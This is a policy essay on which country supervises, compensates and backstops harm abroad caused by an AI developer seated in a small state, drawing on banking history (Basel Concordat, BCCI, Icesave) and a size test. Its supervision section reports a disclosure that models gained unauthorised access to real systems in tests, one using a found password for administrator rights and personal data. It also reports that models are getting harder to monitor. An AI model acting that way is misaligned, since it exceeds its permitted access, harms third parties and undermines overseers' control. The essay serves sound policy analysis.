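# Which country answers for harm abroad when a small state is home to a global AI developer

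## Home states, host states and the banking passport

A company that trains AI systems has its legal seat in one country, while people can use its systems almost everywhere. Authorities in its home country can inspect its offices, question its staff and order it to change its practices, but authorities elsewhere mostly cannot, even when their own residents are at risk. This problem is greatest when a small state is home to a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose models, because nearly everyone its systems could harm lives abroad.

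Suppose such a developer has its seat in a country of five million people and serves 300 million users. A user in a second country directs its AI system to break into the computers of a hospital network in a third. Surgeons cancel operations, some patients die, and the losses come to several times what the developer is worth. The hospitals, the families and their government want to know which country answers for the harm.

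Answering for harm involves three jobs. *Supervising* a developer means checking how it works before anything goes wrong, with the power to make it change. *Compensating* the injured means paying them from the developer's assets, its insurance or an industry-financed fund. Acting as *backstop* means paying whatever remains once those sources run out. One state can do all three jobs, or several can share them. A government willing to supervise may refuse to be the backstop, as British and Dutch savers learned in 2008 when the Icelandic bank holding their Icesave deposits failed.

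Banking supervisors have been dividing these jobs between countries since the mid-1970s, using settled terms. The home state is the country where a bank has its legal seat and holds its licence. A host state is any other country where people use the bank's services. (Newspapers would say that the small country "hosts" the developer, but here it is the home state.) A home-host mismatch occurs when the home state holds the power or the duty but most of the possible loss falls in host states. "Home state" and "host state" also apply to AI developers, though there may be no licence for a developer to hold.

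### The passport, step by step

The European Community went further than anyone else in dealing with the mismatch. Its rules now cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under what bankers call the passport, a bank licensed in one EEA state can operate in all the others without further authorisation.

A bank with its head office in Luxembourg that wants to collect savings in Portugal applies for a licence once, in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg supervisor then monitors the solvency of the whole bank, that is, whether its assets exceed its debts by enough to absorb losses. When the bank opens an office in Lisbon, the Luxembourg supervisor notifies its Portuguese counterpart, but the Portuguese authorities do not license the bank again. Every EEA state must have a guarantee scheme, a fund that banks pay for and that compensates customers up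 to a limit when a bank fails. Luxembourg's scheme must cover depositors at the bank's branches in other EEA states, including the savers in Lisbon.

The legislators explained why Portuguese savers turn to the home state's fund rather than a Portuguese one in the recitals of Directive 94/19/EC, the 1994 law on guarantee schemes. Recitals are the explanations that precede a directive's articles. The EFTA Court, which rules on EEA law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, reproduces them in its *Judgment of the Court* (2013) in the Icesave case. Recital 7 notes that a branch needs no authorisation in the host state and that the home authorities monitor its solvency. The legislators concluded that the branch could only belong to the home state's scheme, because they saw a link between supervising a branch's solvency and guaranteeing its deposits. In recital 25 they called deposit protection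 an "indispensable supplement to the system of supervision" because it creates solidarity among all the banks in one market when any of them fails.

The banks that finance the Luxembourg fund answer to the same supervisor that let the failed bank trade. If that supervisor is careless, the local banks pay, so they have a reason to complain before a bank fails. A Portuguese fund would pay for mistakes that no Portuguese official had the power to prevent.

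The directive also required banks to tell customers which scheme covered them and for how much, in the language of the country where the branch was. Schemes had to cover at least 20,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor) per depositor, and savers could sue the scheme for that money. The EU replaced the directive in 2014 with one that set a higher limit, but the home scheme still pays.

Under recital 23, banks should in principle finance the scheme themselves, its financing capacity should be in proportion to its liabilities, and none of this should endanger the stability of the home banking system. A small state with one very large bank will struggle to meet all three conditions at once. The directive makes the home side responsible for supervision and compensation but does not specify who pays if the scheme runs out of money. Recital 24 protects a state from liability to depositors once it has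 set up a scheme "ensuring the compensation or protection of depositors" on the directive's conditions. In the Icesave case, the court had to decide how much a state must do to earn that protection.

Insurers have a passport too. Gable Insurance, licensed in Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people, insured builders in France against claims for defective work until it became insolvent in November 2016. French insurers with claims against it then sued the Liechtenstein supervisor for failing to supervise it properly. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2021) on the dispute, the EFTA Court recalled that the whole insurance market rests on a single licence and home-state control, and added that such a system needs compliance with EEA law to function.

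### A branch, a subsidiary, or no office at all

Much depends on the legal form a company uses abroad. A branch is legally part of the foreign company. It may have a local address, staff and manager, but a customer who signs a contract there has signed with the company abroad. A subsidiary is a separate local company with its own capital, which the foreign parent owns or controls. A bank can also sell directly across the border without either, by post, telephone or website, and the EEA passport covers this as well as branches.

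These forms affect what supervisors can usefully examine. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), an agreement among the supervisors of the main industrial countries, treats a branch's solvency as indistinguishable from the whole bank's, so checking the branch alone reveals little. A subsidiary can be sound while its parent is failing, or the reverse, so both states have something to supervise. The table sets the 1983 division of supervision beside the EEA's rules on guarantee schemes. The 1983 text deals only with establishments, so the entries for direct sales come from EEA law.

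| | Branch | Subsidiary | Direct sale from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's contract is with | the foreign company | a separate local company | the foreign company |
| Supervision of solvency | home state | host and home state jointly | home state |
| Supervision of liquidity (having cash to pay debts as they fall due) | host state first | host state first | home state |
| Guarantee scheme in the EEA | home state's | host state's | home state's |
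| Property within the host state's reach | whatever the branch holds | the subsidiary's own assets | usually little or nothing |

The Basel Committee's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) compared the law of three countries. In Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, a liquidator winds up a foreign bank as a single entity, and creditors worldwide share its assets. In the United States, the authorities treat a foreign bank's local branch as a separate company. They gather all the bank's assets in the country, pay the branch's creditors first and send any surplus to the liquidator at home. A host state with American-style law can therefore protect its own residents even when the home state does nothing, if there are assets on its territory to seize.

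An AI service that a developer sells online resembles the direct sale. The customer opens an account on a website, or a local software firm connects its product to the developer's model, and the contract is with a company abroad. The host state may find no staff to question and hardly any property beyond the next month's subscription payments. Icesave's customers also dealt only with a website, but Icesave was legally a branch. A developer may also open a local sales company, which is legally a subsidiary. But the model, the people who can alter it and most of the money usually stay with the parent, so the sales company gives a host supervisor much less power than a banking subsidiary would, unless the host state requires real capital and control to be held locally.

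Banking and AI also differ in who gets hurt. A failed bank mainly hurts its depositors, whose direct losses cannot exceed their balances, and a guarantee scheme can look up who they are and what they are owed. The hospital patients in the example never had an account with the developer, and their losses have no such limit. Banking's division of supervision between home and host states therefore carries over to AI more easily than its compensation schemes.

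### What each bank failure changed

The division in the table took about twenty years to develop, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Most of the changes, then and since, came after a bank failure exposed a gap in it.

Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank with large foreign-exchange dealings, failed in 1974. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the leading industrial countries of the day, set up what is now the Basel Committee. According to the committee's own history, one early aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision. Its 1975 paper became known as the Basel Concordat. *International co-operation in banking supervision* (Blunden 1977), written by a Bank of England official who was the committee's first chairman, describes how supervision was divided between home and host authorities. The host authority had primary responsibility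 for the liquidity of branches and the solvency of subsidiaries, while the solvency of branches was essentially a matter for the home authority (the Basel texts call it the "parent" authority).

This closed the gap that arose when each side assumed the other was supervising a foreign office. But Blunden told his listeners that the rules barely amounted to guidelines, that supervisors still disagreed about what counted as a foreign establishment, and that some popular offshore centres had virtually no supervision. He could point to one success, in 1976, when supervisors in four countries together handled the collapse of a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud with little disturbance.

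Banco Ambrosiano of Milan was a harder test. It had about 80 subsidiaries when it failed in the summer of 1982, and *Italy*, the New Bagehot Project's case study of the rescue, notes that many were in tax havens that did not cooperate with Italian supervisors. The Italian treasury minister put the losses that came through them at 900 billion lire. Italian banks and the Bank of Italy kept the Milan bank open until a new bank could take over its sound business. The new group left out the old one's overseas subsidiaries, according to the newspaper report *New bank plan* that August, and foreign banks that had lent to the Luxembourg holding company faced a default of up to $500 million. Luxembourg did not regard the holding company as a bank, and the Italian authorities had no authority there. Watanabe's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展*, a history of cooperation through the Basel Committee, traces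 the revision of the Concordat directly to this affair.

The revised Concordat of 1983 explicitly covered holding companies, stating that authorities should ensure that a holding company within a group was adequately supervised, or else not let the bank operate it. The revision also incorporated consolidated supervision, a principle the committee had adopted in 1978, under which the home authority examines a bank's worldwide business as a whole. This expanded the home authority's responsibility, and the solvency of a foreign subsidiary, which in 1975 had been primarily the host's concern, became a joint one. Under the revision, a home authority that found the host's supervision inadequate should extend its own as far as practicable, or discourage the bank from staying there. A host authority that found the home supervision inadequate or non-existent should discourage the bank from operating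 on its territory, or forbid it if the law allowed.

All of this was voluntary. *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report to the US Congress by its audit office, the GAO, pointed out that the committee had no power to make its members change their laws. It also described "competition in laxity", in which banks move their offices to where the rules are weakest and supervisors at home loosen their own rules in response.

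The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, BCCI, had by then spent more than a decade exploiting exactly that. Its holding company and one of its two main banks had their seat in Luxembourg. The other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, which did not regulate the banks it licensed. BCCI's managers worked in London. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the report on BCCI that Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown wrote for the US Senate, the Luxembourg authorities did not supervise the group because it did no banking business there, and the Bank of England regarded it as a foreign bank and so as another regulator's responsibility. BCCI also used two firms of auditors, one for each half of the group, and neither saw the whole. On 5 July 1991, after the accountants Price Waterhouse had reported widespread fraud, supervisors in several countries acted together to close BCCI, which had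 about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries.

Investigators drew different lessons from BCCI. The Senate chapter puts much of the blame on the international arrangements, under which each authority looked after its own country's interests and none thought of BCCI as primarily its own problem. Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated for the British government, concluded that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead, but he wanted no radical recasting of the international framework, according to the ministerial statement in Hansard (1992). Lord Peston, for the opposition, found the statement complacent and asked whether anyone had resigned. The 1983 Concordat supports Bingham up to a point, since it already set out what host authorities should do about a bank with inadequate home supervision. Host authorities had known for years that BCCI was such a bank, but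 no rule obliged anyone to act on this. American regulators had blocked its open attempts to buy banks in the United States, and the Bank of England had called it the most difficult bank it dealt with.

The committee came close to that view itself. While it was still deliberating, IELR's *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (1992) reported that it might bar banks from poorly supervised countries from running branches in the main industrial ones. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), published that July, did something milder. The committee still thought the Concordat's principles sound, but it rewrote some of them as standards that its members expected each other to meet:

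- a home authority that can actually supervise the whole group must be in charge of every international bank;
- a new foreign establishment needs the prior consent of both the home and the host authority;
- the home authority must be able to collect information from the bank's offices abroad;
- a host authority that finds any of this missing may impose restrictions or refuse entry.

To deal with home supervisors that existed only on paper, the 1992 text required a host authority to form its own opinion of the home authority, based on its legal powers, past dealings with it and how it worked in practice. If the home authority fell short and was making no effort to improve, the host could still let the bank in, but only if it supervised the local offices itself. An authority that did nothing was treated as having accepted the Concordat's division of responsibilities, which made it harder to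 claim later that another authority had been responsible for the bank. In 1995 the European Community responded to a related problem by requiring a bank to keep its head office in the same state as its registered office.

BCCI's British depositors turned to the British guarantee scheme, which had made nearly 9,000 payments by October 1992. Under the directive that the Community adopted in 1994, depositors at a London branch of a Luxembourg bank would have claimed the minimum from Luxembourg's scheme. The passport came into force at the start of 1993, a year and a half after BCCI closed. The Basel standards had just recognised host authorities' right to judge the home supervisor and refuse entry, but within Europe host authorities largely gave up that right and relied on common rules to hold every home supervisor to an adequate standard.

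Common rules were not enough in the financial crisis that began in 2007, because national supervisors had reasons to go easy on their own banks and losses still crossed borders. Blunden had said in 1977 that placing banking supervision under an international authority would take a political commitment that "neither exists nor is conceivable in the foreseeable future". Euro-area governments made that commitment in 2012, after rescuing banks had driven first Ireland and then Spain to ask their neighbours for loans. On 4 November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's most significant banks, about 120 at the start, and left the smaller ones to national authorities. A bank normally qualifies if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they are at least €5 billion and exceed a fifth of its home country's annual output. The ECB therefore also supervises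 medium-sized banks in very small countries.

The ECB acts as both home and host supervisor for those banks throughout the euro area. This removes the problems of a home authority that might favour its own bank and a host authority that had no say. The mismatch over who pays remained, because deposit guarantees stayed with national schemes when the ECB took over. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway stayed entirely outside the arrangement.

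Elsewhere the older division still holds. The Basel Committee lists the 1983 Concordat as current, although it has marked the 1992 standards as superseded. The Committee's general principles for banking supervision now cover the subject. The version in force since April 2024, which Better Regulation reproduces, has a principle on home and host supervisors that still cites the 1983 text.

### AI developers cross borders without a licence

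No country issues AI developers a licence that other countries have agreed to recognise. A developer in a state of five million people can offer its system worldwide as soon as it is ready. It needs a website, a way of taking payment and some rented computers, which may be in a third country. The home authority, if there is one, has no duty to notify anyone abroad.

On paper this leaves host states freer than they are with banks. A Portuguese supervisor cannot turn away a Luxembourg bank because it lacks a Portuguese licence, but Portugal and the EU may set whatever conditions they like for AI services offered to people there, wherever the seller is based, and the EU has set some. However, a bank has to ask before it opens, and most of the Basel Committee's arrangements depend on that request, because it lets the host authority examine the home supervisor's competence, demand access to information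 or refuse. An AI service is usually in use before any official has had reason to ask who supervises its developer.

The passport was also a bargain in which host states gave up their own licensing in return for a home supervisor with defined duties and a home fund with a defined minimum. Nobody has made such a bargain over AI. A saver in Lisbon can find out which authority supervises the bank and which fund will pay if it fails, but the hospitals in the example can't find this out for the AI system, because nobody had to settle who would supervise it or pay for its failures before it reached them.

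## The Icesave failure of 2008 and who paid its savers

Around the end of 2005, rating agencies and analysts began criticising Iceland's banks for lending far more than they held in deposits. Landsbanki, one of the country's three big banks, looked for deposits abroad because Iceland, with about 300,000 people, had too few savers. In October 2006 its London branch launched Icesave, an online savings account with some of the highest interest rates in the British market. By January 2008 Icesave held £4.9 billion in deposits.

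The fullest account is the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), a chapter of the report that Iceland's parliament ordered after the banks collapsed. Landsbanki owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, whose staff ran the Icesave accounts from day to day. But Landsbanki kept the deposits in its own British branch, because British rules on large exposures would have limited how much a subsidiary could pass to the rest of the group. Landsbanki could move money freely from the branch, and it used most of what it moved to repay its own earlier borrowing and to make new loans.

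Landsbanki's choice to run Icesave through a branch also put British savers under the Icelandic guarantee fund. Sigurjón Árnason, one of the bank's two chief executives, told the commission that nobody had imagined the fund would become the main issue. Kaupthing, another of the three banks, also started its British online accounts in a branch, but soon moved them to a subsidiary because the British press was asking about the Icelandic fund. When Kaupthing failed in the same week as Landsbanki, the British guarantee scheme was responsible for its British savers.

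### A fund sized for a small failure

Iceland's Depositors' and Investors' Guarantee Fund, a private foundation, started work on 1 January 2000 under the law that implemented the 1994 directive. Banks and securities firms chose four of its six board members, and the minister of business affairs chose the other two. A central bank official managed it part-time. The fund owed each depositor at least 1.7 million krónur (ISK), an amount tied by law to the euro and equal to €20,887. If its money ran out, the board could borrow, but the member banks owed nothing beyond their statutory contributions.

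Banks had to contribute enough to keep the guarantee fund's assets at 1% or more of the previous year's average guaranteed deposits. Because the requirement was based on the previous year, the fund fell behind when deposits grew quickly, and in 2007 they more than doubled, from about ISK 1,000 billion to ISK 2,300 billion. Banks could also meet part of the requirement with letters of guarantee, which were promises to pay later and became almost worthless once the banks that had signed them failed. *The Depositors’ and Investors’ Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general*, the commission's chapter on the fund, puts the fund's assets at the end of September 2008 at ISK 13 billion, or about 0.4% of deposits of more than ISK 3,100 billion. The Icelandic supervisor had calculated that summer that the fund guaranteed ISK 722 billion, of which it could have paid less than 2%.

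A deposit guarantee fund can cope when one small bank fails and the others refill it. Icelandic officials noted in 2008 that the failure of a single savings bank, Sparisjóður Mýrasýslu, would empty Iceland's fund. By March 2009, according to the EFTA Court, 93% of the country's commercial banking sector had failed, so almost no banks were left to refill it.

The Special Investigation Commission criticized the failure to adjust the fund after banks began collecting online deposits abroad, which completely changed the fund's obligations. It did not blame the 1% rule itself, because other Nordic countries had similar rules and nobody in Europe expected a scheme to hold enough for a general collapse. It also found no negligence in how Iceland had implemented the directive. The ministry's 2007 review of the law began with a request from Landsbanki and the industry's association for exemptions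 that would have reduced the banks' payments. In December 2007 the reviewers concluded that contributions could stay as they were. Their chair drafted a bill the next month, but the minister decided not to introduce it because the markets were too unsettled.

The board was no more active. One member was a Landsbanki executive, who must have known how quickly Icesave was growing. From February 2008 the board's chair was also the acting head of the ministry's staff. She discussed the fund's weakness repeatedly with other officials that spring and summer, but the subject does not appear in the minutes of the board's two meetings between the annual meeting in February and 1 October.

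### Eight months of warnings

In early 2008 British newspapers began asking whether Icelandic banks were safe. Between 10 February and 22 April savers withdrew close to £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of the deposits. Landsbanki survived, but according to central bank minutes of 30 March, Árnason called Icesave and Landsbanki's large corporate deposits "two time-bombs".

The British supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, wanted Landsbanki to move the accounts to Heritable, which would have made the British scheme responsible for them. Landsbanki's lawyers advised in February that the move would take about six months. The bank would also have had to transfer about a fifth of its total assets to Heritable to back the deposits, and it would have lost free use of the money. When the withdrawals stopped in April, Landsbanki told the British supervisor that the move was now a medium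 or longer-term plan. The governors of Iceland's central bank continued to believe until 14 July that preparations were under way.

On 29 May 2008 Landsbanki opened Icesave in the Netherlands, again through a branch. The Special Investigation Commission called the choice of a branch "nearly incomprehensible", because Dutch law did not restrict transfers from a subsidiary as British law did. The bank's only explanation was that it had started setting up a Dutch subsidiary too late. Dutch savers deposited €1.7 billion in just over four months.

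The Dutch central bank, which also supervises banks, told Landsbanki on 14 August that it would not tolerate further growth. The next day an official of the Icelandic supervisor, relying on the bank's half-year results, wrote back that "Landsbanki's business is healthy". Deposits kept rising, and the Dutch central bank believed it had no power to stop them. A Dutch government inquiry later concluded that it did have the power. The commission agreed, provided that the Netherlands had properly written the relevant EU directive into Dutch law.

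In July the British supervisor got Landsbanki to agree to move the accounts by the end of the year. In August the bank asked to move the deposits first and some of the assets later, which would have left British institutions with the loss if the bank failed in between. The British refused. The Icelandic supervisor wrote to London to support the request, and on 2 September Iceland's minister of business affairs made the case in person to Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, who asked where he should send the bill.

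The commission blamed Landsbanki's directors first, but it also accused the government and regulators of "extreme negligence", according to The Independent. The central bank had foreign reserves of £1.2 billion in mid-2007, when the London branch owed its depositors £5.5 billion. It could print krónur but not pounds, so it could not have rescued Landsbanki from a run by British depositors, and the commission thought this should have been obvious by then. The authorities could have made foreign deposits more expensive for the banks by requiring them to hold more reserves against those deposits. Instead, the central bank lowered that requirement for foreign branches in March 2008. Ministers, the supervisor and the central bank each told the commission that pressing for the move to a subsidiary had been somebody else's job.

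Icelandic officials also had not settled whether the state would back the deposit guarantee fund. On 31 July 2008 British officials asked for an assurance that Iceland would lend to the fund if necessary. The reply of 20 August promised what any "responsible government" would do, including "assisting the Fund" to raise money. The head of the Icelandic supervisor thought that the directive obliged the state to help, and the business ministry apparently agreed. The central bank's governors disagreed, and the finance ministry's top official warned against accepting responsibility too quickly. Nobody sought outside legal advice until after the banks had collapsed. The British Treasury could therefore read the letter as a promise, although the Icelandic government had not decided whether it was one. On 28 August the Dutch central bank gave two reasons for wanting Icesave to stop growing in the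 Netherlands, one of which was uncertainty about the Icelandic state's role.

### October 2008

Landsbanki needed £200 million to keep its London branch open on Monday 6 October. Iceland's central bank had just made a large loan to Kaupthing and refused to lend Landsbanki the £200 million, expecting savers to withdraw far more than that. The Icesave websites stopped working the same day, and customers in both countries lost access to their money. Shortly before midnight the Icelandic parliament passed an emergency law, and on 7 October the supervisor took control of Landsbanki. The British government froze the bank's assets the next day.

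The supervisor used its new powers to divide the bank. Between 9 and 22 October it transferred the deposits held in Iceland to a new state-owned bank, so customers there never lost access to their accounts. The prime minister had already promised that deposits in Iceland were fully safe. That promise did not cover Icesave's savers, who remained creditors of the old bank as it was wound up.

The emergency law also moved depositors at both domestic and foreign branches ahead of the bank's other unsecured creditors, which later mattered a great deal to the savers' governments.

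### The host states pay first

Landsbanki had joined the British and Dutch deposit guarantee schemes to top up its Icelandic cover. Formally, those schemes owed savers only the part above the Icelandic minimum, up to £50,000 in Britain and €100,000 in the Netherlands. In late 2008 the two governments paid the Icelandic part as well, without waiting for Iceland. The United Kingdom compensated retail savers in full, including amounts above £50,000, at a cost of £4.5 billion. The Netherlands paid savers up to €100,000 each, for a total of €1.43 billion. British councils, universities and other large depositors had to claim from the old bank instead.

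After several extensions, the Icelandic fund had until 23 October 2009 to pay the minimum, and it missed the deadline. By then the savers had their money, and Iceland was in dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over whether Icelandic taxpayers should guarantee the fund's debt to the British and Dutch governments.

Iceland at first seemed willing to pay. On 11 October 2008 its finance ministry announced that the state would compensate each Dutch saver up to €20,887 with money borrowed from the Dutch government. In 2009 Iceland reached similar agreements with Britain and the Netherlands, under which the two governments would lend the Icelandic fund about €3.8 billion and the Icelandic state would guarantee repayment.

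That came to roughly €12,000 per inhabitant of Iceland. The whole Dutch payout was less than €90 per inhabitant of the Netherlands, and the whole British payout was a little over £70 per inhabitant of the United Kingdom. Iceland was also borrowing from the International Monetary Fund at the time and had restricted transfers of money abroad to protect its currency.

The Icelandic parliament approved the first agreement on the condition that the guarantee would end in 2024, even if some of the debt was still unpaid. The lenders rejected that condition, and parliament then accepted a version without the time limit. The president refused to sign it, which sent the law to a referendum, and on 6 March 2010 98% of voters rejected it. In December 2010 negotiators reached a third agreement, with interest of about 3% and up to 30 years to repay. The president again referred the decision to voters,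 and nearly 60% rejected the agreement in April 2011. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway follow EEA law, took Iceland to the EFTA Court and lost in January 2013.

### What the failed bank repaid

The savers' governments got their money back from Landsbanki. Early figures put the old bank's assets at about ISK 1,743 billion and its debts at up to ISK 3,197 billion. If all its creditors had ranked equally, each would have received about 55% of what it was owed. The assets were enough to cover the depositors because the emergency law put them first and the Supreme Court of Iceland upheld their priority.

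Repayment took more than seven years because the estate had to collect on loans and sell assets gradually, and it needed permission under Iceland's currency restrictions to send money abroad. The Dutch finished first. According to DutchNews' *Finance ministry sells Landsbanki debt to clear Icesave loan* (2014), they had received €811 million by August 2014 and sold the rest of their claim for €623 million, which together matched what they had paid out. Central Banking's *Dutch central bank sells claims on failed Icelandic lender Landsbanki* reported that the buyer was Deutsche Bank. The interest was still unpaid, and a court case over an estimated €100 million continued.

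On 11 January 2016 the estate of the old bank, renamed LBI, paid the last ISK 210.6 billion it owed to priority creditors, according to LBI's *Exemption from Capital Controls* (2016). Four days later the British government announced that it had received its final £740 million. HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016) put the total recovered at £4.6 billion, including the proceeds of litigation, against £4.5 billion paid out. The difference of £0.1 billion was a very small return for more than seven years without the money.

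The voters who rejected the loan agreements could not have known the outcome. Under Icelandic law the fund took over the claims of the savers it compensated, so it would probably have recovered the €3.8 billion from the estate. The guarantee would then have cost Icelanders mainly interest and exchange-rate losses. A lower recovery would have left them with a debt they could not limit.

A failed bank is more likely than most failed companies to repay its creditors eventually, because its borrowers keep repaying their loans. An AI developer that fails because its system caused a disaster may own little besides a model nobody wants to use and contracts that customers are cancelling. A host state that compensates the victims first, as Britain and the Netherlands did for Icesave savers, may never get most of its money back.

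The British and Dutch schemes reached a separate settlement with the Icelandic fund, which the Central Bank of Iceland's *Exemptions and foreign exchange transactions related to Icesave* (2015) announced on 18 September 2015. The fund paid them ISK 20 billion, not far above the ISK 16.5 billion it had held at the end of 2008. The fund, which Icelandic banks had financed, was the scheme the directive had made responsible, and this was the only part of the cost it paid.

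British and Dutch taxpayers, and the British financial firms that fund the UK compensation scheme, lost the use of their money for years. A group of 83 British creditors, many of them councils and universities, sold their claims early and recovered a little over 95% on average, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Councils and other creditors sell £140m in claims against Icelandic bank*. Landsbanki's bondholders and the banks that had lent to it lost the most, because the emergency law ranked them behind the savers.

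## Testing whether a home state is too small

Iceland's size explains why its guarantee fund could not pay the Icesave savers, but a larger country could also have had a passive supervisor and a minister who argued the bank's case abroad. A size test for the home state of an AI developer should therefore check whether the state can pay for harm the developer causes abroad, whether it can supervise the developer, and whether it wants to, when it gets the tax revenue and jobs while people elsewhere bear the harm.

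### Can it pay?

The most a home state might have to pay is the gap, which is the harm minus whatever the victims can collect:

gap = harm − collectable assets − insurance

In an invented example, a developer has its seat in a state with 400,000 residents and a GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) of €30 billion. Its AI system causes €20 billion of harm abroad. The victims collect €5 billion from the developer's assets and €1 billion from its insurers, which leaves €14 billion uncompensated. That is 47% of the state's GDP, or €35,000 per resident.

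The Icesave loans that Icelandic voters rejected came to roughly €12,000 per resident, about a third of what the €14 billion comes to per resident. The real difference is larger, because Iceland could expect Landsbanki's estate to cover much of the debt, whereas the €14 billion is what remains after the developer's assets have run out.

If the state borrowed the money on terms like those of the last Icesave offer, with 3% interest and 30 years to repay, it would owe about €714 million a year. That is 2.4% of GDP, or nearly €1,800 per resident. A government could in theory afford this, but lenders would have to offer 3% to a country that had just taken on a debt of almost half its GDP, and its voters would have to accept worse terms than the ones Icelanders turned down.

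Nobody knows the size of the harm in advance, so an official may learn more by calculating how much harm could be compensated. That amount is the largest shortfall the state could cover, plus the collectable assets and the insurance. If the invented state could cover 10% of its GDP, or €3 billion, and the assets and insurance came to €6 billion, the total would be €9 billion. If an accident did more harm than that, some victims would go unpaid even if the government had promised to pay them.

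The ECB's size rule for banks in very small countries would not work for AI developers, because it compares a bank's assets with a fifth of the country's GDP. In the invented state, a fifth of GDP is €6 billion. A developer with total assets of €5 billion would stay below that threshold but could still leave a gap of almost half of GDP.

Insurance is unlikely to reduce the gap by much. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and had to list the risks for investors. The company wrote that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*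 (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Insurance had already failed to pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a modest sum by the company's standards, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in the subject.

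### Can it supervise?

A supervisor needs access to what the developer is doing and enough staff who understand the technology. Paying for this is the easiest part, since the state can charge the developer a fee, as the ECB charges banks. Finding the people is harder. An authority with 100 specialists would employ one in every 4,000 residents of the invented state, a share equal to about 21,000 people in Germany. The developer would be hiring from the same small pool and could pay more. An authority funded by one company's fees also has reason to worry about losing that company.

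A supervisor's access has to include the developer's internal work, because harm can begin before a model is on sale. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. A supervisor who examined only finished products would have learned of this afterwards, if at all.

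The company also told investors that its models were becoming harder to monitor and that their autonomous work could outpace human reviewers. If a developer with thousands of engineers has that difficulty, an authority of 100 people cannot check everything itself. It will rely on what the company chooses to report, as the Icelandic supervisor did when it used Landsbanki's half-year results to assure the Dutch that the bank was healthy.

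To test whether a home state is too small, an official should therefore ask it to show its legal powers and some evidence that it has used them. The official should check whether the state's staff can read test results before a release, question engineers in private, run their own tests on an unreleased model and order the company to withdraw a model. The official should also check whether they can do any of this when the computers are in another country.

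### Does it want to?

Economists have studied this question for banks. In *The Financial Trilemma*, Dirk Schoenmaker (2011) argued that countries can have any two of a stable financial system, banks that operate freely across borders, and national control over financial policy, but not all three.

His model describes governments deciding whether to put money into a failing bank. Call the total benefit of a rescue to all countries B, its net cost C, and the home country's share of the benefit h. A government acting for everyone would rescue the bank whenever B is larger than C. A home government acting alone will do so only if its own share of the benefit covers the whole cost:

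h × B > C

Suppose rescuing a bank costs €10 billion and prevents losses of €30 billion. A home country that would bear 80% of those losses avoids €24 billion in losses, so it pays for the rescue. A home country that would bear only 20% avoids €6 billion, less than the rescue costs, so it lets the bank fail. Countries could share the bill, but if they start negotiating only after the bank is in trouble, each can hope that the others will pay. When no country gains enough to pay alone, the talks can easily end with nobody paying.

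Schoenmaker used 2005 figures for the world's 60 largest banks to see where this mattered. On an average of their shares of assets, income and staff, American banks had 78% of their activity at home, Asian-Pacific banks 86% and European banks 53%. He saw two options for Europe. Host states could insist on local subsidiaries with their own capital, which would reduce integration, or Europe could move supervision and rescues to the European level. In *Trans-Tasman Cooperation in Banking Supervision and Resolution* (2019), he applied the model to Australia and New Zealand, whose banking systems share four large Australian banks, and explored a banking union between the two. Money and Banking's *The Other Trilemma* argues that governments have to arrange cooperation in advance and make it credible.

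For AI, protection from serious harm takes the place of financial stability, and the problem looks worse. If a state of five million people is home to a developer with 300 million users, and harm falls evenly on users, the state's residents bear at most one sixtieth of it. If the state counted only harm to its own residents, it would spend €50 million a year on supervision only if that prevented at least €3 billion of harm a year worldwide. It would not spend that much to prevent €1 billion of harm a year.

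The model applies less well to compensation after an accident. A bank rescue prevents further losses, some of them at home, whereas compensating foreign victims does not undo the harm. The home state would gain little beyond better relations with its neighbours, so on this reasoning it would rarely pay voluntarily. Schoenmaker's assumption that the home country has the most to gain from a rescue is also usually wrong for a small state with a global developer. A large host state may pay first to protect its own people, as Britain and the Netherlands did for Icesave savers.

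The model also leaves out what the home state earns from the company. Suppose the developer in the invented example pays €300 million a year in tax, or 1% of GDP. If the state never pays for harm abroad, an accident costs it little more than that income. If it must pay the €14 billion gap, one accident costs it about 47 years of the tax. A duty to pay therefore gives the government a reason to supervise strictly. European legislators made the same link between payment and supervision for bank deposits.

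But the duty may not be enough. When the chance of such an accident is below about 2% a year, the expected cost is less than the €300 million, so a government that considered only expected cost would still gain by leaving the developer alone. A prudent government would give more weight to a loss it could not survive, while one that expects to refuse payment or leave office first would give it less.

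### Do AI companies choose lax countries?

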